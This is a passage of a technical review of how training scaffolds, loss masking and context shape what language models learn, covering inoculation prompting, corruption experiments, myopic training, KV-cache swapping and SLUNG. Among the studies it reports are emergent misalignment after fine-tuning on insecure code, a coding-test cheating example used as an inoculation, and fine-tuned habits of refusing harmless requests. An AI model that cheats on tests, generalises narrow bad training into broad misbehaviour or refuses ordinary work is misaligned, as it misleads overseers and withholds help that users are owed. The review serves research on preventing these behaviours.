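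The two-weight example also makes the scaffold and the general route equally reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave small classifiers two features. One indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but larger in scale. When the difference in scale was big enough, the networks relied more on the less reliable feature, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were nearly unbiased, probably because the data favoured one weighting of the features, whereas every division between the weights fits the data in the two-weight example. The experiments used small networks and image classifiers, so they only suggest that a model could rely on a prominent scaffold more than on better evidence in the task.

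In real models, a scaffold can be partly present. In the example, a cue that half resembles the scaffold ($s=0.5$ after training at $s=1$) would produce an output of 3. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that new prompts brought back a trained behaviour more strongly when they put the model into an internal state closer to that of the training context. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one model family. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), bad behaviour that training had tied to a special token also appeared in response to ordinary English synonyms, though its frequency varied widely between runs.

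The most serious limitation is that nobody can determine the feature strength $s$ from a prompt in advance. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly in general. They put a meaningless trigger string in front of every training example and removed it for testing. The misalignment appeared anyway, so the model had not tied it to the string. Setting $s$ to 0.1 in the example would fit this result, since the string would then contribute only 1% of the output, but that value is chosen after seeing the result.

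Other irrelevant prompts have had an effect. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models with fixed sentences, such as a remark about the rotation of Venus. In five of seven setups, at least some of the learned traits were noticeably weaker without the sentence. In a sixth, which taught models to answer in capitalised Spanish, the irrelevant sentences made the traits generalise better. The seventh was inconclusive. Each result comes from a single training run. Together with the trigger result, they suggest that a model can come to depend on a constant scaffold but does not always do so.

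### More dependent than what?

The claim that training "strengthens dependence" is made relative to three baselines, and the example with $s=1$ is enough to evaluate it against two of them.

| Model | Output with the scaffold | Output without it | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with the scaffold always present | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained with the scaffold never present | not trained | 4 | none learned |
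| Trained with the scaffold present and scored | 4 | undetermined | undetermined |

Training widens the gap from 0 to 2. This happens only if the scaffold is present in all the examples, some error remains for training to reduce, and the model can detect the scaffold. The model also improves without the scaffold, from 0 to 2. Such partial transfer occurs in practice. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that 44–88% of a trained shift in belief survived a change of system prompt.

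Real training can also shrink the gap. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) used a long prompt in reinforcement learning to teach an agent not to exceed its authority. Cutting the prompt to one line lowered the untrained model's safe success rate by 3.70 percentage points and the trained model's by only 0.24. The trained model succeeded about 97% of the time with either prompt. This was a milder test than removing the prompt entirely, because the model still had one line of instruction.

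In the example, the same training with $s=0$ throughout ends at $b=4$, so training with the scaffold leaves the model 2 short when the scaffold is absent. Gao and colleagues saw a shortfall of this kind when they tested a model without the web domains that had opened every training document. The comparison assumes that training without the scaffold would have worked. It may not work on problems that the model never solves without a hint, and then even partial transfer from hinted training is a gain. With an informative scaffold, as in the artificial grammars, the gap between performance with and without the scaffold can grow without any such shortfall.

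The argument about prediction and the example don't establish whether *masking* the scaffold makes the model more dependent on it than scoring it does, because both involve only errors on the answer, which are the same either way. Scoring the scaffold would also train the weights that build its internal representation, which could make $s$ larger or smaller. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes scoring metadata early in pretraining and masking it later, on the hypothesis that the model has by then learned to use it. That hypothesis is about the order of scoring and masking. Only a direct comparison of scored and masked scaffolds can show which makes the model more dependent.

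### When dependence should not grow

A model should not, in the long run, rely on an irrelevant scaffold that varies between examples. Suppose half the examples have $s=1$ and half have $s=3$, while the desired output stays at 4. A perfect fit now requires both $b+w=4$ and $b+3w=4$, so $b=4$ and $w=0$. Any variation in $s$ is enough in principle, though slight variation gives a weak signal.

Varied prompts usually still have something in common, such as their meaning or the markers around them. In one setup, Riché and Warncke trained models to answer in French and playfully. When they trained with a fixed prompt asking for playfulness and then removed it, the models showed both traits less. Training with thousands of rewordings of the prompt instead restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness, which was the unwanted trait. In most of their other setups, the unwanted trait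 came back too. They also warn that the tokens marking off the system prompt can tie a behaviour to having a system prompt at all, even when its content changes every time.

Dependence should also stop growing once the model does what training asks with the scaffold present. If the example starts at $b=0$, $w=3$ with $s=1$, the scaffold already produces most of the desired output. Training splits the remaining error of 1 equally and ends at $b=0.5$, $w=3.5$. The gap grows by only 0.5, but the model's output without the scaffold also rises by only 0.5. If $w$ starts at 4, there is no error to correct, so the gap stays at 4. Gershman describes the same effect in animals, called blocking, in which a cue that already predicts the reward prevents learning about a second cue that arrives later.

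Inoculation prompting deliberately uses this effect. A trainer who has to use data containing an unwanted behaviour adds a prompt that asks for the behaviour, then removes the prompt after training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When the prompt was removed, the model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. The prompt had already made Spanish likely during training, but not capitals, so the model still had to learn those.

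In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts using these names worked as inoculations after this training but not before it. The prompts' wording and position stayed the same and only the model's response to them changed, so this is good evidence that the starting weights matter.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly each of many prompts produced an unwanted behaviour before training. They then correlated this with how well training with the prompt kept the model from showing the behaviour when the prompt was removed. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. One exception was a worked example of cheating on a coding test, which was among the better inoculations for Mixtral although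 it produced no cheating before training.

Some of the protection may come from the model learning less of the behaviour overall, as well as from tying it to the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that part of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time. The two-weight example doesn't show this effect, because its output always reaches 4 when the scaffold is present. It models the behaviour that training targets, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect.

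Finally, examples that lack the scaffold but have the same target output remove the ambiguity. Fitting even one of them requires $b=4$, and fitting the examples with the scaffold then requires $w=0$. Training reaches this solution slowly when few examples lack the scaffold. With $s=1$ and a step size of 0.1, both weights first climb toward 2, almost as if every example had the scaffold. The gap falls back to 1 after about 140 steps if 10% of the examples lack the scaffold, and after about 1,400 steps if 1% do.

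Meanwhile, the average loss barely reflects this dependence. With 1% of examples lacking the scaffold and $b$ still near 2, the loss is about 0.02, compared with 8 at the start, so training looks almost complete while half the learned effect still depends on the scaffold. In a real model, omitting the scaffold from 10% of examples can be enough. When Gao and colleagues left the web domain off that share of documents, the model no longer performed worse without it.

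The order of the examples also matters. Suppose training with the scaffold finishes at $b=w=2$ and a second phase omits it. Only $b$ gets a gradient in that phase, so it rises to 4 while $w$ stays at 2. The model now does the task perfectly without the scaffold, but adding the scaffold raises the output to 6. Gao and colleagues saw a similar lasting effect, without the overshoot, in a model that trained with web domains for the first 90% of its run and without them for the last 10%. Adding an invented domain suited to each test still raised the model's average score by 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 for a model that had never trained with domains.

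## Experiments that separate predicting a token from using it

Ordinary training uses every token both as a target and as context, so when bad text makes a model worse, it is hard to tell which use caused the damage. Yuan and colleagues separated the two by giving a model one version of a text to read and another to predict. They found that masking the loss on known errors repaired none of the damage, but marking the same errors in the input repaired about 40% of it.

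### One text to read and another to predict

If $c$ is the text the model reads and $y$ is the text it has to predict, the loss on token $i$ becomes

$$\ell_i=-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid c_{<i})$$

and training minimises the sum of these losses as before.

In ordinary training, $c$ and $y$ are the same. Yuan and colleagues made a copy of the training text with about 10% of its tokens replaced, then used the corrupted copy as $c$, as $y$, or as both. In an invented example, "bucket" replaces "cup" in the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup and drank it". The last row of the table adds a loss mask for comparison.

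| Training condition | Word to predict after "into a" | Word that later predictions read |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | cup | cup |
| Error as target only | bucket | cup |
| Error as context only | cup | bucket |
| Error in both roles | bucket | bucket |
| Loss mask on the error | none | bucket |

They compared two kinds of error. For random errors, they replaced a word with one from anywhere in the vocabulary. For predictable errors, they used a small language model to rank the possible next words based on the preceding text, then took the replacement from those ranked 10th to 50th. They left out the top nine because these often include the original word or a close variant. Neither method uses the words that follow.

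Across 128 positions, a GPT-2-large model trained on clean text had a mean loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable errors and 17.4 on the random ones. Those losses correspond to probabilities of about 1.8%, 0.14% and 3 in 100 million.

The main experiment used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), trained from scratch on nine billion tokens of web text under each condition. Damage was defined as the increase in a model's loss on clean text over that of the model trained on clean text. When the errors were both targets and context, random and predictable errors did similar damage, even though random errors were much harder to predict. Random errors did more damage when the errors were only targets, and predictable errors did more when they were only context.

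This reversal was consistent. The context-only model did worse than the target-only model on 95.1% of 19,531 test passages when the errors were predictable, and better on 99.6% of them when the errors were random. The reversal also appeared in SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch, and in Qwen3 models that had already finished pretraining. At a 10% error rate in these further runs, predictable errors did 0.06 to 0.09 less damage than random ones as targets and 0.04 to 0.07 more as context. At a 3% rate, the differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.01. Two of the settings had three runs each with different random seeds, and every run showed the reversal.

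### Why plausible errors do more damage as context

The text before a token is its prefix, and the text after it is its continuation. A replacement for the token can fit one but not the other. For example, "bucket" is a possible word after "She poured the tea into a", but it makes the continuation "and drank it" more surprising.

Yuan and colleagues separately varied how well a candidate word fit the prefix and how well it fit the continuation. They measured fit to the prefix by the word's probability at its position, and fit to the continuation by how well a small model predicted the next 16 tokens once the word was in place. They then built four sets of errors, one for each combination of good or poor fit to the prefix and the continuation, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on each.

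| Fit to the continuation | Effect of a better fit to the prefix on damage as a target | Effect on damage as context |
|---|---|---|
| Good | less damage | slightly less damage |
| Poor | less damage | more damage |

The damage an error does as a target therefore depends on how well it fits the prefix. Training on a plausible wrong target raises the probability of a word that should have some probability anyway. The damage an error does as context depends on how well it fits both the prefix and the text that follows, and is greatest when the error fits the prefix but misleads the model about what comes next. All eight runs used the same random seed, so the small improvement in the first row is the least certain of the four effects.

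The original random and predictable errors fitted the continuation about equally well, so fit cannot explain why the predictable ones did more damage as context. The score path may explain the difference, although the experiment did not examine the models' internals. A head can learn to attend less to bad tokens only if their keys differ from those of good ones. A random word clashes with its prefix, so the network can detect the clash at that position and learn to discount the word at later positions. A predictable error looks like a correct word, so a model that learns to discount it will probably discount some correct words too, which would hurt its predictions on clean text.

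Text written by a language model is an extreme case of a predictable replacement, because the model chooses each word to fit the prefix. Normally the model also writes a continuation to suit that text. Yuan and colleagues tested generated text with a continuation that does not adapt to it. They had GPT-2-medium overwrite 32-token stretches of human text, then measured the loss on the first human token after each stretch. Random tokens in the same places raised this loss by 6.4. Generated text raised it by 8.7 when the model sampled freely and by 9.6 when it always took the most probable token.

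In training, generated text also did less damage than random tokens when used as a target, but more when used as context. When the tokens served as both, generated text did less damage overall (0.009, against 0.028 for random tokens, with one kind of sampling). A trainer who saw only the combined result would conclude that generated text was safer and miss that it does more harm as context.

### Masking errors whose positions are known

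Trainers who want to limit what a model learns from particular tokens often mask their loss, as Wang and colleagues did with toxic sentences. Yuan and colleagues tested this under ideal conditions, with predictable errors in both roles and a mask at exactly the corrupted positions. They measured the share of the damage that the mask recovered:

$$\text{damage recovered}=\frac{\text{loss with errors}-\text{loss with errors and mask}}{\text{loss with errors}-\text{loss with clean text}}$$

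They also tried a *reliability flag*, which uses the same knowledge of the positions in a different way. The flag keeps every loss term but adds a learned vector to the input at each position:

$$h_i^{(0)}=e(z_i)+s\,r_{m_i}$$

Here $e(z_i)$ is the ordinary input vector for token $z_i$, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the learned vectors for reliable and corrupted tokens, and $s$ sets their strength, which is 0.5 in these runs. The model predicts each token before it receives that token and its flag as input, so the flag cannot help it predict the error and can affect only later predictions. At test time, every token is flagged as reliable.

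| Intervention | Damage recovered, GPT-2-large | Damage recovered, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask at the errors | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag at the errors | 39% | 41% |
| Reliability flag at random positions | −1% | not tested |

The negative figures mean that masking the errors made the model slightly worse than leaving them in the loss. On GPT-2-large, the masked model beat the unmasked one on only 17% of test passages, while the flag lowered the loss on 97% of them. Placing the flag at random positions had no effect, so the benefit came from marking where the errors were, not from the extra vectors.

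The mask also complicates this result because it removes the wrong targets without supplying right ones, so the model trains on about a tenth fewer targets. The wrong words came from a language model's ranking of plausible continuations, so a model may still learn something about grammar and topic from them. If so, losing this signal could have cancelled out a benefit of masking them. A run that masked the same number of correct targets in clean text would help to measure the effect of having fewer targets, but Yuan and colleagues do not report one.

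The context-only runs do not have this problem, because they supply the correct target at every position. Predictable errors still did more damage in these runs than in the target-only runs throughout training. This is better evidence than the mask test that most of the harm from plausible errors comes through the context role. The flag is also good evidence, since it undid much of the damage while leaving all the wrong targets in place. It cannot undo all the damage, because the wrong targets also do some harm and the correct words are still missing from the context.

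The errors in these experiments are noise in the pretraining text, whereas a scaffold is text that helps the model. The models were also tested only on clean text, so the experiments did not measure a dependence gap. The results do show that text can change a model by serving as context, and that the change persists when the text is gone. They don't show whether training with a helpful hint leaves a model better or worse without it, because training favors using errors less and hints more.

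### Cutting the gradient to earlier positions

An error on a later token can train a model to use an earlier one by changing how the later position reads the earlier position or what the earlier position computes. The corruption experiments do not separate these effects. Some older experiments by Wu and colleagues on whether language models plan ahead come closer to doing so.

One experiment used *myopic training*, in which later positions could read earlier ones as usual, but the gradient from a later loss could not pass back into the vectors at earlier positions. The resulting increase in loss is called the *myopia gap*. The gap should be large if models depend on pre-caching, and small if later positions mostly read breadcrumbs, which are features that earlier positions computed for their own predictions.

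The gradient cut still allows some updates to how the network processes masked text. Wu and colleagues treat the key and value weights as part of the later position, so later errors can still adjust how the network turns an earlier vector into a key and a value, but not how it builds that vector.

To see what happens when pre-caching is essential, they made up a task with random numbers $x_n$ as inputs:

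$$y_n=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p\\[4pt] x_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A second input indicates which of two outputs the model has to produce. The sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up the last ten in its second. Without computing the sines in advance, which is called pre-caching, it would have to compute all ten from the raw numbers in a single layer.

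| Loss divided by $p$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so myopic training achieved almost nothing. Normal training worked even at $p=0.01$, where there is a 90% chance that no later position uses a given sine. Linear readouts confirmed that in the normally trained models, the sine of the current number was available after the first layer, and the sines of the previous ten numbers only after the second.

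The result was very different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that received no information from earlier positions. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. The myopic model did better than the normally trained one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to read, but fell behind later.

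They also trained a new model that read the vectors of the finished, normally trained model and only had to predict the next token at each position. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normally trained model's, so the normally trained model lost very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones.

When the researchers repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with each increase in model size from 70 million parameters upward. They describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. These runs fine-tuned models that had already been pretrained normally, so even the myopic versions started with whatever pre-cached features the models had learned. The comparison therefore measures how well those features survive fine-tuning, as well as how much a model needs them.

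The gaps were larger in arithmetic, even without a larger model. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, GPT-2 reached 99% accuracy with normal training and 26% with myopic training. In another test, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The longer padding helped the normal model, which then solved 99% of the hardest problems, but the myopic model's accuracy on them fell from 39% to 5%. This is probably because the normal model learned to use the positions of the extra zeros for intermediate calculations, which myopic training does not reward.

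Small models trained on ordinary text can thus learn to use earlier tokens well even when the computation at those tokens does little to prepare for later ones. If the same holds for a masked scaffold, updates through the later positions that attend to it would matter more than updates through the scaffold's own positions, and blocking the gradient at the scaffold would do little to stop the model from learning to use it.

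But Wu and colleagues scored every token, so the loss on each position's own prediction kept training the model to compute useful features there. They found that in Pythia-410M the gradient from this loss was consistently larger than the gradient from later losses. Most masked positions have no loss of their own, so their features have to come from earlier training or from weights shared with scored positions. The padding zeros are closer to a masked scaffold, because they are trivial to predict and the model learns little from predicting them. In that case, cutting the gradient from later losses did a lot of harm.

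### A later replication with a larger gap

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) repeated myopic training on simple children's stories. Its four-layer models had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, averaged over ten runs. That gap of 0.76 is much larger than the 0.12 for GPT-2, although these models were far smaller.

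The two studies differed in their data, length of training, and where they stopped the gradient. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping it after the network has computed the earlier tokens' keys and values, so later errors cannot adjust the key and value weights through those tokens. Wu and colleagues had kept that part of the masked-side update. The different stopping points may explain some of the larger gap, but no experiment has compared them directly.

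The myopic models still represented grammar, including parts of speech and the relations between words, about as well as the normal ones. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far through the story a token was. In a separate toy task, the model had to find the token that had most often followed the letter "A". This requires marking every token that comes after an "A" and then comparing how often each marked token occurs. Myopic models could not learn the task because marking a token does not improve the prediction made at that token's position.

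Rofin and colleagues identified a third way for a position to acquire a feature, which they call circuit sharing. Because all positions share the same weights, a feature that training develops at one position can appear at another without any gradient passing through the second. They measured this in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so the model doesn't need to track them for its immediate prediction. It still tracked them, though less well than the squares that did matter. The table gives the estimated contribution of each part of the gradient to the model's representation of the irrelevant squares.

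| Source of the gradient | 95% interval for its contribution |
|---|---|
| The position's own next prediction | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions that read the position (pre-caching) | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights trained through other paths | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Circuit sharing contributed the most. These figures come from one trained model and a board game, but the mechanism applies to any transformer. Features that a model learns at scored positions can still appear at a masked scaffold's positions, even if the trainer also blocks every gradient that would pass through those positions.

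Their last experiment examined why upcoming words can often be read from a model's current vector. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they removed features one at a time and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. The features that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less than others to predicting upcoming words. The ability to anticipate words therefore seems to come mostly from breadcrumbs, even in a model that does some pre-caching.

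### Training only one side

*PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a system designed to let several specialised models share the work of reading a prompt. When a model generates an answer, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. *PrefillShare* used the original model to read the prompt and trained a separate copy to write the answer from the resulting cache. Only the answer counted in the loss, and no gradient reached the weights that processed the prompt, so training did not change how the prompt was processed.

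The copy learned about as well as a fully fine-tuned model. With Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 25.9% to 71.4%, compared with 71.3% for full fine-tuning. Across six maths, coding and tool-use benchmarks and two model sizes, the copy was never more than 0.9 points behind full fine-tuning. *Activated LoRA* (2025) likewise reports no loss of accuracy from a method that adapts the weights only for tokens after a certain point and leaves the cache for earlier tokens unchanged.

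These results show that reading-side updates can be enough, but normal fine-tuning also changes the prompt side. When Woo and colleagues replaced a fully fine-tuned model's prompt cache with the original model's, accuracy collapsed because the two sides had adapted to each other during training. Prompt-side updates alone can also be enough. *SUN* (2026) describes passing gradients through a frozen answer-writing model to train only the weights that process the prompt, and reports accuracy comparable to full fine-tuning.

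Normal fine-tuning may mainly change how a model processes the prompt or how it writes the answer, depending on what it teaches. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models of up to eight billion parameters on twelve tasks and swapped prompt caches between the trained and original versions. Response habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly depended on which version's cache was used. The original model adopted the habit when given the trained model's cache, and the trained model mostly lost it when given the original's. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly depended on the weights used to write the answer.

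That last finding is hard to reconcile with the collapse in maths accuracy that Woo and colleagues saw after a similar swap. The tasks and training methods were different, and Loos and Eberle found that trained models seemed to rely less on their caches after full fine-tuning or with higher learning rates. The division between habits and skills is therefore tentative. Swapping caches also can't identify which gradient produced a change, only where the change ended up. Because of circuit sharing, an altered prompt representation need not have come from a masked-side update.

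Swapping had most of its effect at a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the markers between speakers. These tokens were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions the model sees consistently during training, and that the behaviour influences the answer from there. If they are right, a fixed system prompt could carry a trained behaviour even though its words give no information about the answer. This might be why some trained traits weakened when Riché and Warncke removed an irrelevant sentence that had appeared in every example.

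## What a model learns from text it is not trained to write

Models can learn something useful from reading bad text, even though it made them worse in the corruption experiments. Moderation software has to recognise abusive language, but its developers don't want it to write any. Ordinary training on abusive text teaches a model to write it as well as recognise it, and if the text is deleted, the model doesn't learn to do either. Wang and colleagues developed SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate) to teach only recognition. It keeps risky text in the training data and changes how that text counts in the loss.

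The method works because the loss on a text is a sum. If harmless text $y$ follows a risky passage $s$, and $x$ is everything before them, the ordinary loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(s,y\mid x)=-\log p_\theta(s\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$$

The first term trains the model to write the risky passage $s$, and the second trains it to use $s$ as context. A loss mask on $s$ removes only the first term, so the model still learns to use the passage.

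Masked SLUNG does this. Unlikelihood SLUNG instead replaces each risky token's loss with a penalty, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. The penalty is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9.

| Treatment of a risky token | Its own loss | Gradient on its logit | Direct effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $-\log p$ | $p-1$ | rises |
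| Masked SLUNG | 0 | 0 | none |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | $-\log(1-p)$ | $p$ | falls |

Later tokens can still read the risky token under all three treatments.

### Learning to recognise toxic comments

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Starting from a late checkpoint, they repeated the last 1,020 steps of pretraining, about four billion tokens, with some of the documents replaced by toxic ones from Reddit. OLMo's developers had filtered the original data for toxicity, so it contained little toxic text.

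The Reddit documents contained about 212 million tokens, roughly 5% of the total. Not all of this text was toxic. A classifier sorted the sentences into three groups, and the five models in the comparison differed in how training treated each group.

| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent |
| Low-risk | scored | absent | absent |
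| Toxic | scored | scored | scored |
| Masked SLUNG | scored | masked | masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | scored | scored | penalised |

The control is the original OLMo model with its training completed. The researchers ran each of the other methods three times, varying the order of the data and the choice of Reddit documents.

The control was trained without the toxic sentences and without 97 million tokens of harmless Reddit writing, with its slang, arguments and replies. If the masked model recognised toxicity better than the control, this harmless text might be the reason. The low-risk model helps test that possibility because it also learned from harmless Reddit sentences, but without the toxic sentences around them. The main difference between it and the masked model is therefore that only the masked model could read the toxic sentences as context. The masked and toxic models differ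 in whether training also rewarded writing those sentences.

To measure how toxic each model's generated text was, Wang and colleagues had it continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset built for such tests. The model always chose its most probable next token, and an automatic rater scored each continuation from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

The researchers measured understanding with CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. They ran each model on the comments and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the vectors from the model's last layer to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

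The paper plots these two scores and describes how the models compare, but it doesn't list the values. It does list each model's perplexity on harmless Reddit text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity of its output | Recognition of toxicity | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | lowest | lowest | 18.78 |
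| Low-risk | below the toxic model | no improvement | 17.19 |
| Toxic | highest | below both SLUNG models | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | below the toxic model | above the toxic model | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | below the toxic model | above the toxic model | 17.91 |

Harmless Reddit text did not improve recognition, so the masked model's gain came from having the toxic sentences in its context. This could happen because the model still uses masked text to predict the text that follows. Suppose one user insults another, who answers "There's no need for that." The answer is much easier to predict if the network has represented the previous sentence as hostile. The loss on the answer therefore trains the network to represent hostility, even though no loss trains it to write the insult.

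The low-risk documents also had gaps where the toxic sentences had been, which could have made them less useful to learn from. But the low-risk and masked models predicted harmless Reddit text about equally well, so the gaps probably did not matter much.

The unlikelihood model is weaker evidence for the context role. Its penalty is largest where the model gives a toxic word high probability, so the penalty itself trains the model to recognize when one is likely. Its training loss also included the possibly toxic sentences, which the masked model's loss excluded. Of the four retrained models, it had the highest perplexity on harmless Reddit text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved it away from Reddit-like writing in general. This is plausible because the classifier labels whole sentences, so the penalty also applies to the ordinary words in an insult.

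According to the paper's abstract, SLUNG improves understanding without increasing toxic output. The results fall slightly short of that claim, since the control wrote the least toxic text. In a smaller set of runs, with one billion training tokens and a single run per setting, the researchers varied the amount of toxic text from 20 to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition in both the toxic and masked models. It also made the masked model's output more toxic, though much less than the toxic model's. The classifier may have missed some toxic sentences, which the model would then have learned to write. Training on the scored text could also have made the output more toxic through the shared weights.

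The advantage remained after brief instruction tuning on 150,000 examples. Recognition improved in every model, and the two SLUNG models still had the best combinations of high recognition and low toxicity.

### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Wang and colleagues fitted these weights to 8,000 labelled comments and tested the probe on 2,000 others. A high score shows that the model's vectors contain information about toxicity that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses this information when it writes.

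Suppose a last-layer vector has two entries, and the second is 1 for a toxic comment and −1 for a harmless one. A probe that reads the second entry will classify every comment correctly. But the model turns this vector into logits by taking its dot product with each word's output vector. If all the output vectors have zero as their second entry, the second entry of the last-layer vector has no effect on the model's predictions. To show that a model uses the entry, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the predictions change.

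A probe also learns about toxicity itself, from thousands of labels. Even if a model had learned nothing about toxicity, its vectors would still contain some information about the words in a comment, and a probe could use that. The useful evidence is therefore the difference in scores between models tested in the same way, not the score of any one model.

The choice of layer also matters. The probe read the last layer's output, which gets no gradient at most positions in a masked sentence, so the masked model got little direct training to encode toxicity there. Much of the information about toxicity in that output probably came from lower layers, which the losses on later tokens do train. In the toxic model, the last layer was trained to predict the next toxic word, which may have left less room for a simple signal of toxicity. This might explain why the toxic model's probe did worse, but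 the experiment did not test it.

Moderation may not require the model itself to use the information, because a developer can attach a probe and use the probe's output directly. With a scaffold, the concern is how it changes the model's answers, so the model's own use of the information matters. A second SLUNG experiment looked at answers.

### Answering questions about authors without naming them

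Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, who could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. They trained it on the answers without the questions, treating the authors' names as the risky tokens, and then asked it the questions. They wanted the model to learn about something without reproducing it, as a developer might want with copyrighted material.

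One answer in the data describes how Jaime Vasquez's true crime books were received. When his name is masked from the loss, the model still reads it and is still trained to predict the words that follow, including those that describe his work. Other authors write in other genres, so the model can reduce its loss by learning which facts go with which name. At test time the question supplies the name, so the model can use what it learned without first generating the name itself.

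GPT-4o judged whether each answer was fully correct and whether it contained any correct information that was not in the question. The figures are averages over three runs, except those for the original model.

| Model | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Names scored | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
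| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The model trained with masked names achieved about 70% of the improvement in fully correct answers that ordinary training produced, and 79% of the improvement in partly correct ones. It learned these facts from sentences about authors whose names it was never trained to write. This is more direct evidence than a probe score that the model uses the names, because it had to respond differently to different names to answer correctly. The grading is less certain, because the researchers checked GPT-4o's grades against their own judgement on only 15 answers.

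Ordinary training may have worked better because a model that repeats the author's name before giving a fact recreates the word order it saw in training. The masked model usually leaves the name out, so it has to connect the fact to a name in the question, a format it never trained on.

The drop in names from 57.5% to 4.1% is harder to explain. The original model often copied the name from the question. The mask has no direct effect on a name's probability, so without some other influence the model would have kept copying names as often as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to generate a token is enough to discourage it, but this can't be the whole explanation.

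That influence probably came from the scored tokens. When the names are masked, none of the training targets is a name, so the model learns to write prose without them. Asked what one author is best known for, the model trained with scored names began with her name, while the model trained with masked names began with "She". The masked model could still tell the names apart when it read them, since it matched them to the right facts.

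### Preventing a model from memorising private text

A model can copy a name from a question, but if it completes a phone number that is not in its input, it must have memorised the number. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested whether a loss mask prevents such memorisation. They added an invented 59-token signature, including a name, street address, phone number and email address, to 100 emails from the Enron company archive. They then fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the archive, once with the signature included in the loss and once with it masked.

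After training, they gave each model the first 11 tokens of the closing, which ended with the name, and generated 100 continuations. They also generated 100 texts from a blank prompt. The table shows how often the complete signature appeared.

| Prompt | Passes through the data | Signature scored | Signature masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the signature | 1 | 86% | 0% |
| Start of the signature | 3 | 100% | 0% |
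| Blank | 1 | 15% | 0% |
| Blank | 3 | 47% | 0% |

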